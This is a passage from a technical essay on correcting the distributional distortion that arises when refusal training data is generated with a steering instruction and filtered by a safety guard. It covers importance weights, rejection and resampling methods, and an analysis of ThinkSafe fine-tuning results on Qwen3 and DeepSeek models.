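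Even so, these are small changes to a model. The spread corresponds to a chi-square divergence of about 0.0009 per token, less than a tenth of the 0.01 in the earlier example. An instruction to refuse presumably changes the model more than a few training updates do, at least at the start of an answer. For reasoning traces of several thousand tokens, exact weights look unusable unless the effect of steering fades quickly. *VESPO* (2026) similarly calls naive importance sampling over whole answers "impractical" for reinforcement learning.

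Developers have responded by changing the weights. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a method used to train the Qwen3 models in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*. They take the ratio for the whole answer and raise it to the power 1/T, where T is the number of tokens, which gives the geometric mean of the token ratios. Without this step, they note, changes at a few tokens can swing the ratio dramatically. They then exclude answers whose normalised ratio is too far from 1. The upper limit in their experiments was 1.0004, which allows a full ratio of about 1.5 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 55 for one of 10,000.

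The normalised ratio stabilises training, but it is no longer an importance weight, so averaging with it doesn't recover the target distribution. A common alternative weights each token by its own ratio and leaves out the ratios of earlier tokens. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that this lowers the variance but introduces a systematic bias, because it ignores how likely each model was to reach that point in the answer.

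Limits on the weights can also favour answers of certain lengths. Mao and colleagues show that a fixed limit on the full ratio excludes long answers more often, because their ratios vary more, while a fixed limit on the normalised ratio excludes short ones more often. Letting the limit on the log ratio grow with √T kept the exclusion rate nearly even across lengths. A developer who capped the correction weights of refusals ranging from one sentence to several pages would face the same problem.

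Degenerate weights damage training. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics with answers from a copy up to ten updates old. They capped the weights at 8, which had delayed failure longest of the caps they tried. The effective sample size fell first, then the model moved sharply away from the copy that generated its data, and accuracy collapsed. Their remedy scales the learning rate by the square root of the effective fraction, so the model learns less from batches dominated by a few answers. Together with a change to the reward baseline, this kept training stable with data up to 128 updates old.

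*Advantage Matching* (2026) tracks the minimum, mean and maximum importance weight of whole answers during training and finds that the mean departs from 1, which it treats as a sign of mismatch between the two models. But mismatch alone cannot change the expected weight, which is 1 for any proposal that covers the target. A sample mean away from 1 suggests that a few large weights dominate the batch or are missing from it, or that the recorded probabilities differ from those the sampler used.

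### The same model with and without extra text

The closest case to prompt steering is in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026). A model attempts a problem, receives a written critique, and tries again with the first attempt and the critique in its prompt. The researchers then train it to produce the second answer from the original problem alone. The proposal q is the model with the extra text, and the target p is the same model without it, so the importance weight is p(y)/q(y), as it would be for a refusal instruction.

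In theory, these weights give an unbiased training signal for the model without the critique. But Song and colleagues found that training was more stable and gave better final results without the weights, and that clipping them was also worse than not using them. They conclude that the variance from weighting did more harm than the bias from leaving it out.

One tested variant, which keeps the correct second attempts and fine-tunes on them without weights, is nearly the same as the pipeline for safety data. It did worse than methods that also learned from the incorrect attempts, but that comparison concerns the value of negative examples, not the bias.

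This result does not justify ignoring distortion in refusals, for two reasons. The experiments used a token-level approximation, so they did not test exact weights for whole answers. More importantly, Song and colleagues judged success by reward. If a critique leads the model to a different style of correct solution, the correctness score stays the same. But a developer who wants p+ is trying to avoid changes in style, such as a shift from reasoned refusals to curt ones.

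## Methods for measuring and correcting the distortion

A developer can measure V from answers that the pipeline has already produced. The developer runs each accepted answer through the model twice, once with the added instruction or steering vector and once without it, and sums the log probabilities of the answer's tokens each time. The difference between the two sums is log w. Scoring a finished answer takes much less time than generating one, because the model can process all the tokens in parallel.

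### Estimating V from accepted answers

V is an average over p+, but the accepted answers come from q+. The definitions connect the two. Write E for an average over steered accepted answers to one prompt. Since q+ is p+ multiplied by w/m,

E[w] = Σ p+(y) w(y)² / m = m(1 + V) and E[1/w] = Σ p+(y) / m = 1/m.

Multiplying the two averages removes m:

1 + V = E[w] × E[1/w].

For steering B in the four-answer example, w is 28.5 for the 60% of accepted answers that are curt refusals and 4.75 for the rest. E[w] is 19 and E[1/w] is 0.105, so their product is 2 and V is 1, as before.

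The developer has to do this separately for each prompt, because m varies between prompts. Suppose steering multiplies every acceptable answer's probability by 1.1 on an easy prompt and by 9.5 on a hard one. V is zero for both prompts, but pooling equal numbers of answers from the two would give an estimate of 1.7 for V.

With n answers to a prompt, the estimate from the product of the sample averages is (1 − 1/n)V on average, because each answer's w cancels against its own reciprocal. Multiplying the estimate by n/(n − 1) removes this bias. A single answer always gives an estimate of zero, but two accepted answers per prompt are enough for an unbiased estimate of the average V over many prompts.

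The formula fails if steering removes some acceptable answers entirely. If those answers made up a fraction ε of p+, E[1/w] falls to (1 − ε)/m. Under steering C, which eliminates redirections, the surviving answers all have the same w, so the formula gives V = 0 instead of the correct 0.25.

A separate count of how often each model's answers pass the filter fixes this, because it gives m = α_q/α_p directly. Then V = E[w]/m − 1, and the missing share follows from

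1 − ε = m × E[1/w].

If steering C has an acceptance rate of 95%, m is 9.5 and w is 11.9 for both kinds of refusal. These values correctly give a V of 0.25 and a missing share of 20%. The check also works when steering leaves a few redirections but none appears in the sample. Its precision is limited by the number of unsteered draws. With α_p at 0.1, 900 draws give an estimate of α_p with a relative standard error of 10%, so a loss of 20% of the native answers would be barely detectable and a loss of 2% would be undetectable.

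*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* measures distortion using native answers rather than steered ones. The researchers drew about a million texts from the unsteered model, kept the roughly 2,300 that contained "amazing", and estimated KL(p+‖q+) as the average of log(p/q) over those texts plus log m. This takes far more sampling, but native answers include the kinds that steering suppresses. Even 20 native accepted answers to the phishing request would have a 99% chance of including a redirection, and the developer could then see that the steered model gives it almost no probability.

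For long answers, E[w] and E[1/w] both depend on a few extreme values, so it is safer to look at the standard deviation of log w, written s. If log w is roughly normal, then 1 + V = exp(s²). V is about 0.3 when s = 0.5, 1.7 when s = 1, and 8,100 when s = 3, though no realistic sample could confirm the last value. The KL divergence, KL(q+‖p+) = E[log w] − log m, is less sensitive to extremes. Under the same assumption it equals s²/2, which is only 4.5 when s = 3.

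All of these estimates need the probabilities that the sampler actually used. The developer has to apply the temperature, top-k and top-p settings to both models at every token, rescale the remaining probabilities, and then take the ratio. If the tokens that survive the cut hold 99% of the probability under one model and 95% under the other, leaving out the rescaling causes an error of 4% per token, which compounds to a factor of about 62 over 100 tokens. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* avoids the problem by sampling at temperature 1 with no cut.

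### A second rejection step

Rejection sampling can remove the distortion as well as the unsafe answers. *Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule. The method turns draws from Q into draws from P by accepting each draw x with probability P(x)/(M·Q(x)), where M is an upper bound on P/Q. The overall acceptance rate is 1/M.

The developer can correct the distortion by keeping each steered answer that passed the filter with probability c/w, where w is the answer's steering ratio and c is the smallest ratio of any acceptable answer. Under steering B, c is 4.75. The developer keeps one in six curt refusals and all the other accepted answers, which leaves half of the accepted answers. Of these, 20% are curt refusals, 60% are refusals with reasons and 20% are redirections, the same proportions as in p+. Since 95% of steered draws passed the filter, 47.5%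 survive both steps, compared with the 10% of unsteered draws that pass the filter.

In general, the surviving share of steered draws is c × α_p, so steering multiplies the yield of plain rejection sampling by c. If steering makes any acceptable answer less likely, c is below 1, and exact correction takes more draws than not steering. In the variant of steering C that leaves redirections at 0.1% of accepted answers, with a 95% acceptance rate, redirections have a w of 0.0475, so about one steered draw in 210 would survive.

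The method is unbiased and gives ordinary unweighted data, but it requires c, which nobody knows for a real model. Using the smallest w in the sample is only a guess, and it discards many answers when w varies a lot. If log w has a standard deviation of 1, about what Mao and colleagues measured for 1,000-token answers, the smallest of 500 values lies about three standard deviations below the mean, and about 8% of the accepted answers remain.

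Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, drop the requirement. In their quasi-rejection sampling, the developer picks any threshold c, keeps every answer with w below c, and keeps each other answer with probability c/w. Answers with w above c return to their correct proportions relative to one another, while those below c stay too rare. Eikema and colleagues prove that the total variation distance from the target is at most the target's share of answers below the threshold.

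For steering B with c = 9.5, this keeps 60% of the accepted answers. A third of the kept answers are curt refusals, so the distance from p+ falls from 0.4 to 0.13. The bound here is 0.8, too loose to be much help. The bound is nearly exact in the variant of steering C, where setting the threshold at the refusals' ratio gives a distance of 0.199 against a bound of 0.2.

In one experiment, they used five prompts as proposals to get GPT-2 texts containing "Wikileaks", a word that appears in about one in 10,000 unsteered texts. Some prompts gave much better trade-offs than others between the share of texts kept and closeness to the target, but a proposal trained towards the target beat them all. In another experiment, the target was biographies of scientists, half of them about women. The trained proposal produced biographies of women 27.3% of the time. Keeping one text in ten raised this to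 44.8%, and keeping one in a thousand raised it to 49.5% but required generating 100 times as many texts for each one kept. For one paraphrasing task, the distance from the target was still 0.42 when only one text in 100,000 was kept.

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* also tested quasi-rejection, on a proposal with a KL(p+‖q+) of about 2. Halving the divergence took 1.36 times as many draws as filtering alone, and cutting it by 90% took almost 10 times as many. The researchers measured divergence only through the position of "amazing" in the text, so the true figures could be worse. Still, partial correction looks practical for short texts.

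One could instead sample from the unsteered model more efficiently. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) records every prefix found to be invalid and subtracts its probability from later draws. The samples follow p+ exactly, and the acceptance rate never falls. This suits grammars, where one bad token makes every continuation invalid. With a guard that judges finished answers, each rejection would rule out only one text, so the gain would be negligible.

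The developer also can't get the right proportions by telling the model what they should be. When Xiao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B a coin's bias and asked for flips, the share of heads was off by about 20 percentage points on average. Having the model carry out the accept-or-reject step in words reduced the error to 6 points. An ordinary random number generator has no such error, so the developer should do the thinning in code.

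### Resampling and capped weights

Rejection discards many answers that still carry information. The alternative is to keep them all and give each a correction weight proportional to 1/w. By the usual measure of effective sample size, 950 accepted answers under steering B are then equivalent to 570 native ones, while exact rejection leaves 475.

If the training software does not accept weights, the developer can draw a new dataset from the old one, with replacement, choosing each answer with probability proportional to its weight. Naesseth and colleagues trace this method, sampling/importance resampling, to work by Rubin in 1987. With 500 accepted answers under steering B, a resampled set of 500 has the right proportions on average, but each redirection appears about twice and about two-thirds of the curt refusals disappear. Only about 258 texts are distinct, barely more than the 250 that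 exact rejection would have kept. Resampling is therefore noisier than weighting and creates duplicates that a model may memorise.

*Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2024) uses resampling to keep toxic expressions out of a model's text. The method draws a sentence from the model and builds a simpler distribution around it, in which each token depends on the original sentence but not on the other new tokens. It can restrict this distribution to sentences without any forbidden expression, which is infeasible for the full model. It then weights the resulting sentences by the model's own probabilities and resamples. The method detoxified text better than similar approaches, but it needs a filter in the form of a logical formula, and a neural safety guard does not have that form.

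Large weights cause most of the variance, so a common remedy is to cap them. Under steering B, the weights are 1 for a curt refusal and 6 for anything else. A cap of 3 gives the same proportions as quasi-rejection with c = 9.5, because min(1, c/w) is a capped weight. The table compares the methods for 1,000 draws.

| Method | Curt refusals | Distance from p+ | Worth in unweighted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
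| Steering B, no correction | 60% | 0.40 | 950 |
| Steering B, capped weights | 33% | 0.13 | 733 |
| Steering B, quasi-rejection | 33% | 0.13 | 570 |
| Steering B, full weights | 20% | 0 | 570 |
| Steering B, exact rejection | 20% | 0 | 475 |
| No steering, rejection only | 20% | 0 | 100 |

(The zero for full weights ignores their small-sample bias, which is serious with only a few answers per prompt.)

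A fixed cap leaves a bias that more data will not remove. In *A population Monte Carlo scheme with transformed weights*, Koblents and Míguez (2012) flatten the weights with a nonlinear function and prove that their estimates still converge to the true values as the sample grows. They found degenerate weights even in simple, low-dimensional problems when the proposal was much wider than the target, and the transformed weights performed far better.

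Pareto smoothing, described in *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018), sets the large weights by a less arbitrary rule than a cap. From S weights, it selects the largest S/5 or 3√S, whichever is fewer (67 for 500 answers), and fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model of heavy tails, to them. It then replaces each selected weight with the value the fitted distribution predicts for its rank, and lowers any that now exceed the largest original weight to that maximum. The other weights stay as they were.

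The fit also produces a diagnostic, k̂, which measures how heavy the tail is. According to *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari et al., 2015), the weights have finite variance if the true k is below 0.5. The error of plain weighting rises sharply as k̂ approaches 0.5, while capped and smoothed weights have smaller errors. Smoothed estimates are usable up to a k̂ of about 0.7 and unreliable above that. A developer can also compute k̂ for a specific quantity, such as the share of redirections.

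With five answers to a prompt, the procedure would select only one weight, which is too few to fit a tail. The developer would have to draw several hundred answers to a few test prompts, or pool the weights m/w across prompts, since they average 1 for every prompt. Smoothing also can't create answers that steering removed. *An importance sampling approach for reliable and efficient inference* (2022) makes the general point that no change to the ratios can compensate for a proposal too far from its target. Like the effective sample size, k̂ can look excellent even when a whole kind of answer is missing.

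### Mixing in unsteered answers

The remedy for missing answers is to draw some answers without steering. In a defensive mixture, the developer generates each answer without steering with probability β and with steering otherwise. The proposal is βp + (1 − β)q, so the correction weight is

1 / (β + (1 − β)w),

which, unlike the weight under token-by-token mixing, can never exceed 1/β.

Mixing with β = 0.5 makes steering C usable. Of 1,000 draws, 525 pass the filter, and about 10 of these are redirections. Each redirection has a weight of 2, compared with 0.16 for a refusal. The effective fraction is 0.36, so the accepted answers are equivalent to about 190 native ones.

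Plain rejection sampling would have produced only 100 accepted answers from the same 1,000 draws, but 20 of them would have been redirections. The mixture therefore yields half as many answers of the kind that steering removes as not steering would. It is also least useful on the hardest prompts. With an unsteered acceptance rate of 0.001, 1,000 draws from the mixture would contain an average of 0.5 accepted answers from the unsteered model. The chance of seeing a rare kind of answer would be tiny, so the data would still have a gap even though the weights are bounded.

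### Sequential Monte Carlo with learned twists

All the corrections so far apply only after an answer is complete. Sequential Monte Carlo copies or drops partial answers, but judging which ones are promising is difficult. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* gives the example of a sentence in which no word may exceed five letters. "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" satisfies the rule so far but has no sensible continuation.

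A twist is a function that estimates how promising the beginning of an answer is. The ideal twist, the counterpart of expected future grammaticality, is the chance that the unsteered model will turn that beginning into an acceptable answer. Suppose the unsteered model opens with "Sure" 92% of the time, whether it complies with the phishing request or redirects, and with "I can't" the other 8%. After "Sure", only the redirections are acceptable, and they make up 2% of all answers, so the chance of an acceptable answer is 0.02/0.92, or about 2%. After "I can't", it is 1. Multiplying each opening's probability by this chance gives 0.02 and 0.08, so a fifth of the answers should open with "Sure", which equals the share of redirections in p+. An instruction to refuse would probably suppress "Sure" altogether.

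No one can compute the ideal twist for a real guard, so *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) trains a model to approximate it. As Naesseth and colleagues explain, the intermediate targets matter only for reaching the final one, so an imperfect twist need not change the final target. If the twist puts the chance after "Sure" at 0.5% instead of 2%, redirections become about four times too rare among the partial answers, and each one that survives has about four times the weight at the end.

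With a finite number of partial answers, the final sample is only approximately right, and its answers often share long beginnings because the algorithm has copied them. The serious failure occurs when the twist badly underrates some kind of opening. The algorithm then drops every answer with that kind of opening early on, and the final weights cannot restore them.

Training the twist requires acceptable answers. If the unsteered model produces them at a tolerable rate, the paper uses rejection sampling to collect exact training samples and saves the twist for faster generation later. Otherwise it trains on weighted answers from sequential Monte Carlo, with the true filter applied to complete texts. If the developer generates the dataset only once, training a twist adds little in the first case, because the rejection samples are already the data the developer wants. A twist that carried over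 to new prompts would be more useful.

### Reasoning data written with the answer as a hint

Researchers who train models to reason have a version of the same problem. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a 6-billion-parameter model write a rationale (a chain of reasoning) for each question and kept the rationales that reached the right answer. For the questions it got wrong, they put the correct answer in the prompt and asked again. If the new rationale reached that answer, they kept it, removed the answer from the prompt, and fine-tuned the model as though it had reasoned unaided. They then repeated the process, using the improved model to write new rationales but fine-tuning the original model each time.

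STaR steers the model with a hint in the prompt and filters the rationales by checking the final answer. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, the method reached 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times larger. Hints also sped up learning on arithmetic. STaR has no step to recover the distribution of unhinted rationales. Even its unhinted rationales don't follow p+, because the model always wrote its most probable continuation. Zelikman and colleagues say this may bias which rationales the model explores.

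If a model treated the hint purely as evidence about what it was going to answer, Bayes' rule would make the hinted rationales follow p+ exactly. In practice, a model that already has the answer can write a justification that would never have led to it. The check cannot distinguish this from real reasoning, since both reach the right answer.

*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) introduces TRICE, a method that targets the unhinted distribution. It uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which approaches a distribution through a series of random updates. TRICE stores one rationale per question, and the first may come from a hinted prompt. Whenever training returns to the question, the current model writes a new rationale without the hint. The new rationale replaces the stored one only if it reaches the right answer. The model then trains on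 the stored rationale if it is correct.

This rule is a case of the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, in which the probability of accepting a new draw depends on the probabilities of the new and old draws under both the target and the proposal. When the proposal is the unhinted model, these terms cancel, leaving an acceptance probability of 1 for a correct rationale and 0 for a wrong one, so there is no need to compute w.

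We can calculate the remaining bias if we hold the model fixed. After t visits, the stored rationale is still the hinted one with probability (1 − α_p)^t, where α_p is the acceptance rate, and otherwise it is an exact draw from p+. With an acceptance rate of 0.1, 35% of stored rationales are still hinted after 10 visits and 0.5% after 50. With a rate of 0.01, 61% are still hinted after 50. Phan and colleagues note that the bias is low only when stored rationales are replaced quickly compared with how fast the model changes, and that replacement speeds up as the model improves.

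Safety data could use the same rule. Before accepting a steered refusal, the developer would try the unsteered model k times and use a passing answer if it produced one. This multiplies the total variation distance by (1 − α_p)^k. Under steering B with ten attempts, curt refusals would fall from 60% to 34% of the data. But safety fine-tuning usually makes only a few passes, and three visits to a prompt at an acceptance rate of 0.1 would leave 73% of the answers steered. The unsteered draws take as much compute as they do in plain rejection sampling, and the steered answer only ensures that every prompt has an answer.

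Using the steered model as the proposal in Metropolis-Hastings would bring back the ratios, because the algorithm would accept a new answer with probability w(old)/w(new), capped at 1. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* tested Metropolis-Hastings with its own proposal and found it much slower than quasi-rejection. Halving the divergence took 10 times as many draws as filtering alone, and cutting it by 90% took 50 times as many.

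TRICE beat STaR on grade-school mathematics and a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and it also beat fine-tuning on human-written rationales. However, TRICE also learns from incorrect rationales and is less likely to neglect hard questions, so its gain doesn't isolate the effect of removing the hint's bias. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) aims for the same target with a different method. It trains a separate sampler to generate rationales in the proportions implied by the model and the known answer, then fine-tunes on the sampler's output.

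### Do weights in the loss change what a network learns?

A developer who keeps all the steered answers would put the correction weights in the training loss:

loss = −Σ cᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ), with cᵢ = m/w(yᵢ).

Importance-weighted training on accepted steered answers has, on average, the same gradient as unweighted training on accepted native answers, as long as steering has not removed any of the native ones. This does not guarantee that a large network will learn the right distribution.

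Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that importance weighting often has little lasting effect on deep networks. They trained classifiers with weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights mattered early in training, but after enough passes most of the networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, partly restored the effect, while dropout, which randomly disables units, did not. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, analysed the condition behind this result, that the network can separate the training data. If a network can fit every example almost perfectly, it doesn't have to fit some worse to fit others better, so their relative weights stop mattering.

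The effect of weighting on fine-tuning with refusals could depend on how many answers each prompt has. Suppose the data contain two answers to the same prompt, a curt refusal with weight 1 and a reasoned one with weight 6. Their probabilities cannot both be 1, and the loss is lowest when they are 1/7 and 6/7. More training only brings the model closer to those values. But if each prompt has a single answer, a large model can memorise all of them, and the weights then have no effect on the final fit, though they would still affect how the model generalises early in training. So weighting should work best with several answers per prompt and few passes over the data.

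*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* provides the best evidence that weights can undo prompt steering. Its recommended method first fine-tunes the model on accepted texts that it wrote with a prompt asking for the required word. The method then samples texts from the current model without the prompt and trains on the accepted ones, weighting each by p+(y)/p_θ(y). These weights have the advantage of becoming more even as the model approaches p+, unlike weights on a fixed steered dataset.

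The weighted updates removed most of the distortion. Self-BLEU, which measures how many phrases the texts share, was 0.032 for five-token phrases in native accepted texts, 0.156 in prompted texts, and 0.040 after weighted training. In a second task, GPT-2 had to write happy endings for stories with sad openings. Prompted stories turned cheerful abruptly and too early. The weighted method again produced texts about as varied as native ones, and it raised the acceptance rate from 0.5% to 30.6%.

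For the same number of draws, this also did better than fine-tuning on native accepted texts alone, because so few native texts passed the filter. But the texts were at most 80 tokens long, and the researchers used 800,000 draws for one required word and 1.5 million for the stories. The stories had only five different openings, while a safety dataset covers thousands of prompts.

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher et al., 2025) trains theorem-proving models towards the same kind of target, one that preserves the relative probabilities of correct proofs. It uses a family of divergences that allow precision to be traded for diversity. The trained models outperformed all earlier methods on coverage, roughly the share of theorems a model can prove in at least one of many attempts. This is encouraging for p+ as a target at a more practical scale, though the proposal was not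 a steered model.

Other work on weighted fine-tuning uses different weights. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes iw-SFT, which aims to favour better answers, as reinforcement learning would. It multiplies each token's loss by the token's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under a reference model, with limits of 0.2 and 1.8. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) reports that Llama-3.2-3B scored 5.13% on a mathematics benchmark after iw-SFT and 8.65% after ordinary fine-tuning. That paper's own method, which weights each token by its current probability, did better than ordinary fine-tuning on nearly every dataset.

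Loss weights can evidently change a language model's results by a large factor, for better or worse, so Byrd and Lipton's finding does not rule them out here. But these experiments measured accuracy in mathematics, and none used 1/w to restore the natural mix of answers. Weighting by current probability could work against that aim, because it reinforces answers that already have high probability under the model. A direct test would be to train models on several steered refusals per prompt, with and without the correction weights, and count the kinds of refusal each model gives.

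## Fine-tuning experiments with steered and filtered safety data

Lee and colleagues trained models on steered refusals, one per prompt, without correction weights, and then tested the models' safety and capability. They did not report V or train a matched model on native accepted answers. We can still learn something about distortion from their results, mostly from comparisons they designed for other purposes.

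### Safety and reasoning scores

Each model wrote one answer of up to 16,384 tokens to each SafeChain prompt. Training took three passes over the data and used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices alongside them. Lee and colleagues chose LoRA because it protects existing abilities, and they acknowledge that full fine-tuning might behave differently. Because LoRA restricts the update, the trained model may end up somewhere between p and q+ and show less distortion than its data.

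The experiments compare ThinkSafe with five other methods. SafeChain's 40,000 answers and STAR-1's 1,000 selected examples come from larger teacher models. SafeKey trains on the STAR-1 examples with extra objectives. DirectRefusal adds the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", to each of 1,000 existing refusals. SafePath uses 400 prompts and trains the model only to begin its reasoning with "Let's think about safety first".

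Llama-Guard-3 classified the answers on three harmful-request benchmarks (HarmBench, StrongReject and WildJailbreak), and WildGuard, another open guard model, detected refusals on XSTest. The safety average below is the mean of the four resulting rates (lower is better). The reasoning average is accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark, with eight attempts per question.

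| Model | Safety, untrained | Safety, ThinkSafe | Safety, STAR-1 | Reasoning, untrained | Reasoning, ThinkSafe | Reasoning, STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.22 | 29.65 | 41.92 | 44.95 | 43.97 | 41.69 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.27 | 17.38 | 25.61 | 64.87 | 64.39 | 65.02 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.58 | 5.05 | 20.36 | 74.47 | 77.18 | 74.62 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.57 | 4.50 | 15.44 | 76.08 | 78.42 | 78.59 |
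| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 50.24 | 42.20 | 47.66 | 53.77 | 57.30 | 52.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 43.73 | 29.46 | 38.02 | 69.18 | 69.61 | 68.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 39.11 | 19.09 | 13.59 | 67.68 | 67.57 | 64.51 |

ThinkSafe made every model safer. Qwen3's average safety score, where lower is safer, fell from 17.44 to 3.04 at 14 billion parameters and from 19.72 to 5.58 at 32 billion. Reasoning scores at both sizes stayed within half a point of their original values.

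STAR-1 training made one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, safer than ThinkSafe did, with unsafe answers to 3.51% of StrongReject requests compared with 26.52%. But after STAR-1 training the model also refused 12% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 1.6% after ThinkSafe, and its reasoning score fell by about three points. The guard had rejected only 0.48% of this model's steered answers to harmful prompts, so a high acceptance rate during data generation did not ensure that the trained model was safe.

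The reasoning results are less favourable to self-generated data than they first appear. On Qwen3-8B, all five other methods also raised the reasoning average, to between 77.98 and 78.91, mostly through a jump on the science benchmark, so something other than the source of the refusals must explain this increase. On the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, most of the gain came from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with only 30 problems.

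The methods also differ greatly in how much data they use. When Lee and colleagues retrained Qwen3-8B with SafePath on ThinkSafe's prompts, SafePath's safety average improved from 20.65 to 11.50, closing more than half of its gap to ThinkSafe's 4.50. Retraining with STAR-1 in a similar way might close some of its gap too.

SafeChain is the fairest comparison on prompts and amount of training. Every SafeChain answer had passed Llama-Guard, as had four other answers to the same prompt. Yet training Qwen3-8B on these answers raised its rate of unsafe answers to StrongReject from 4.47% to 38.95%, as measured by the same family of guards. So training a model only on answers inside S can make it less safe on new prompts. One plausible reason is that the teacher engaged with borderline requests while staying just within what the guard allows, and the student learned to engage.

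### A filter with almost nothing to reject

The total variation distance between a distribution and its filtered version is exactly the share that the filter rejects. The filter rejected 0.16% of Qwen3-8B's steered answers to harmful prompts, so the steered distribution q and its filtered version q+ were only 0.0016 apart on average. ThinkSafe on this model therefore amounts to imitating the prompted model, and any distortion the instruction caused went into the training data nearly intact. The filter had more effect on the smallest DeepSeek model, where it removed 12.86%.

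Lee and colleagues repeated the experiments with WildGuard as the filter, and the safety averages moved by less than one point on every model. The average went from 4.50 to 5.05 on Qwen3-8B, for example, and from 29.46 to 28.52 on the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They take this as evidence that the method doesn't depend on a particular guard. That seems right, and it answers a reasonable worry about using Llama-Guard-3 as both filter and judge. But if both guards accept nearly everything, the comparison shows less, because the two training sets are nearly the same and we should expect similar scores at any value of V.

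In an earlier version of the paper, Lee and colleagues assumed that steering preserves the proportions among safe answers. High acceptance is not evidence for this assumption either, since any rise in acceptance is compatible with it. In the current version, they call higher acceptance and an unchanged target "distinct properties".

They also take the good benchmark scores at 14 and 32 billion parameters as confirmation that the native target is attainable in practice, but a model trained towards a quite different set of safe answers could score just as well.

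### Changing what the refusals contain

The best indirect evidence of distortion comes from a small experiment in which Lee and colleagues generated data for Qwen3-0.6B with four versions of the instruction. The default puts the two sentences about a harmful prompt before the request, and the second version puts them after it. The third asks the model to "evaluate the potential risks of this prompt and provide a reasoned refusal", and the fourth asks it to examine the request's harmful intent and refuse.

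Moving the default instruction to the end made little difference to safety. Asking about risks or intent produced noticeably less safe models. Reasoning scores were stable across all four variants.

If all four instructions satisfied the invariance condition, each dataset would be a sample from the same p+, and the trained models should be equally safe apart from chance. They weren't, which suggests that at least one instruction changed the mix of accepted answers. Lee and colleagues explain the difference in a similar way, proposing that asking for extra analysis instead of a direct refusal may weaken the safety constraint.

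Another possible explanation is that the instructions about risks and intent had lower acceptance rates, which would remove more of the hard prompts. Or they may have produced more unsafe answers that the guard missed. Comparing the four acceptance rates would test the first explanation, and training only on prompts that all four datasets share would remove the problem of missing prompts. Even so, the experiment shows that wording a developer might treat as a detail affects the safety of the trained model.

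Lee and colleagues saw a larger effect when they made a larger change to the answers, deleting the reasoning from refusals but leaving it in answers to harmless prompts. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's safety average rose from 29.5 to 44.4, slightly worse than before any training, and the 8-billion-parameter model's rose from 19.1 to 33.7. On Qwen3-4B, average reasoning accuracy fell from 77.2% to 57.8%. They suggest that training a model to think on some prompts and not on others disrupts its reasoning in general.

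The final refusals were the same in both datasets, so a guard that judges content would presumably accept either version of an answer. But the two versions are different texts, and the two targets, as distributions over whole answers, don't overlap. The result shows that two targets inside S can lead to very different models, in safety as well as style. This makes distortion worth measuring, though the result doesn't show that an instruction causes any.

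The model that generated the refusals also mattered. Lee and colleagues exchanged steered data between the similarly sized Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. Qwen's data improved the DeepSeek model's safety by 14.3%, but the DeepSeek data reduced Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning by 22.6%. An exchange between Qwen3-8B and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model also improved the DeepSeek model's safety, by 25.3%, and made both models reason worse. Data from larger teachers in the same family also tended to reduce the student's reasoning more than the student's own steered data did.

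Both sides of these comparisons used steering, so they are a fair test of a steered teacher against a steered copy of the student. The copy does better, as the theory predicts when KL(q+‖p+) is smaller than KL(t+‖p+). But half of each dataset consists of answers to harmless prompts, which involve no steering, and the description doesn't separate the two halves. Training on another model's solutions to ordinary problems may explain much of the lost reasoning. To isolate the effect of the refusals, one could swap only the refusals and let each student keep its own answers to harmless prompts.

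### Comparisons with online training

Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe, which generates its data once, with two online methods, which keep sampling from the model as it changes.

GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In this experiment, Qwen3-0.6B wrote eight answers per prompt without a refusal instruction. The reward combined the guard's estimated probability that the answer was safe with a check that the reasoning was correctly formatted. A penalty discouraged the model from moving away from the original.

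GRPO took more than 21 hours, about eight times ThinkSafe's total time including data generation. It reached a safety average of 37.0, compared with 29.6 for ThinkSafe, and its reasoning was slightly better.

GRPO is interesting here because its ideal target resembles p+. For a reward r and a KL penalty of strength β, the policy that best balances the two is proportional to

p(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

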